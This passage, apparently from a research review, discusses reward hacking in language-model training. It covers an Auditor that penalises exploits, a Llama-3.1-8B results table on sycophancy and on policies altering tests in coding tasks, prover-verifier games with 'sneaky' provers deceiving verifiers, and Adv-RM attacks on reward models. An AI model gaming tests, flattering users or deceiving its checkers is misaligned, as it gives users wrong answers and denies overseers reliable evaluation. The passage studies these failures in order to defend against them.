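where R is the original reward and γ sets how severely the Auditor's suspicion counts. With γ = 2, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, while one rated at 0.2 keeps 4%. The formula only makes sense for positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward toward zero would raise it.

The experiments measured sycophancy (how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees), gaming in coding tasks (such as altering the tests instead of solving the problem), and excessive length. The table gives some results for Llama-3.1-8B.

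| Method | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Coding tasks gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

The reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses most resembles one hardened by human attacks, because only its training data changed. Retraining reduced gaming from 56.9% to 32.3%, so the adversarial data alone accounted for much of the improvement. But in the sycophancy experiment, retraining also lowered helpfulness by nearly 9 points, while the Auditor reduced sycophancy further with almost no loss of helpfulness.

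Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's advantage to the fact that it checks every response during training, whereas a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model. But the Auditor is also a fixed model and is now part of the optimization target, so a policy trained for long enough could learn to exploit it too.

The Auditor's training carried over only to similar problems. After training on either sycophancy or excessive length, it would rate a genuine response above an exploit of the other kind about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it was trained on one of these and tested on code gaming, or the reverse, the figure was only 55% to 62%. As in Tamber and colleagues' experiments, a developer needs examples of each broad kind of exploit.

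### Attackers with an answer key

The most direct evidence that repeated rounds can help comes from school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, the verifier, to judge solutions written by a larger one, the prover. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, half of them correct. They could label each solution automatically because they knew the answer to every problem.

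They then attacked the verifiers with newly trained policies, which is a harder test than reusing old attacks. Two kinds of attacker were rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. A third was an ordinary policy trained only to maximize the verifier's score, as in reinforcement learning on a reward model. All three generally needed more training steps to find an exploit in later rounds. After the initial round, no attacker found an exploit within 8,000 steps when the verifier had used a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. When it had used a thousandth, two of the three attackers still succeeded until the fourth round.

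Using a larger verifier didn't always help. One as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

The attacker's incentives mattered too. In one version, the sneaky role received the verifier's score for a wrong solution and a fixed penalty for a correct one. The verifier became easier to exploit between the first and third rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky and helpful solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of the mistakes. Ziegler suspected the same problem with the contractors who attacked the injury classifier, so it isn't unique to human attackers.

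Retraining on the outputs of a policy that only maximized the score also delayed overoptimization, but it did not consistently protect the verifier against the deliberate attackers.

The game made the prover less accurate than training on correct answers alone did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check.

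The method needs an answer key, and none exists for insults or dangerous advice. For a safety classifier, people would have to label the sneaky prover's outputs, or the developer would have to trust another model to label them.

### How much carries over to human attackers

These experiments show that retraining a reward model on errors found before optimization starts can delay reward hacking. They are weaker evidence that human attacks would have the same effect.

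The main reason is that the automated attackers resemble the later optimizer. In Adv-RM's simulated experiment, the attacker and the policy started from the same chat model and were trained with the same algorithm, so the attacker was likely to find errors that the policy could also reach. Human attacks come from a different source, and Tamber and colleagues found that protection against one kind of attack can carry over poorly to another. Bukharin and colleagues also tried attacks closer to what a person might attempt, rewriting responses in styles such as Shakespearean English and satire, but none succeeded in the simulated setting.

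Human rounds may still be practical, because Adv-RM needed only about 1,000 attacks per round, the same number of messages that Dinan and colleagues collected in each of theirs. The costs may also be similar. Adv-RM's extra 448 hours would cost about $900 if an hour on an A100 costs $2. Human examples cost Kiela and colleagues roughly a dollar each, so 1,000 would cost about $1,000. People would probably take longer to write attacks on a strong current model, but varied human attacks might remain useful beyond the point at which Adv-RM's more uniform attacks began to do harm.

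Automated methods avoid the cost of labelling by assuming which response in a pair is worse. For Adv-RM's attacks on the two Nemotron models, human annotators didn't confirm the assumption in about a fifth of pairs. Some of those pairs may have been ties, but others would have taught a reward model the wrong preference.

None of these experiments used attacks to harden a classifier with a bounded "safe" score. A bounded score already limits extreme exploits, so a safety classifier might gain less from the same number of attacks.

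### Errors that both models share

The strongest objection to Adv-RM concerns errors shared by the target and reference reward models. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker may miss these errors, but the reward formula suggests that it avoids them. Suppose both models score repeated pleasantries at 3, while a reply without punctuation scores 1 with the target and −1 with the reference. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward is 3 − 10 × 3 = −27 for the pleasantries and 1 − 10 × (−1) = 11 for the missing punctuation. It will learn to leave out punctuation, although a policy that optimizes the target would get more reward from the pleasantries.

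In the simulated experiment, the two reward models differed only in the random order of their training data, so any bias in that data probably affected both. Beigi and colleagues blame shared biases for Adv-RM's weaker results on sycophancy and code gaming. This is plausible for sycophancy because annotators who like being agreed with would pass that preference on to every reward model trained on their choices. A reference reward model trained on different data would help only where its errors differ.

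People could supply the judgement that the reference lacks. A developer could have them read responses that both reward models score highly, which Adv-RM does not search for, and add the bad ones to the training data. People could also write attacks that depend on meaning, such as a flattering answer that endorses a user's mistake, and an automated attacker could then generate variations of each and search for the ones the reward model overrates most. That would leave people more time to find new kinds of error, but someone would still need to read a sample of the variations, because a small change can turn a bad answer into a good one.
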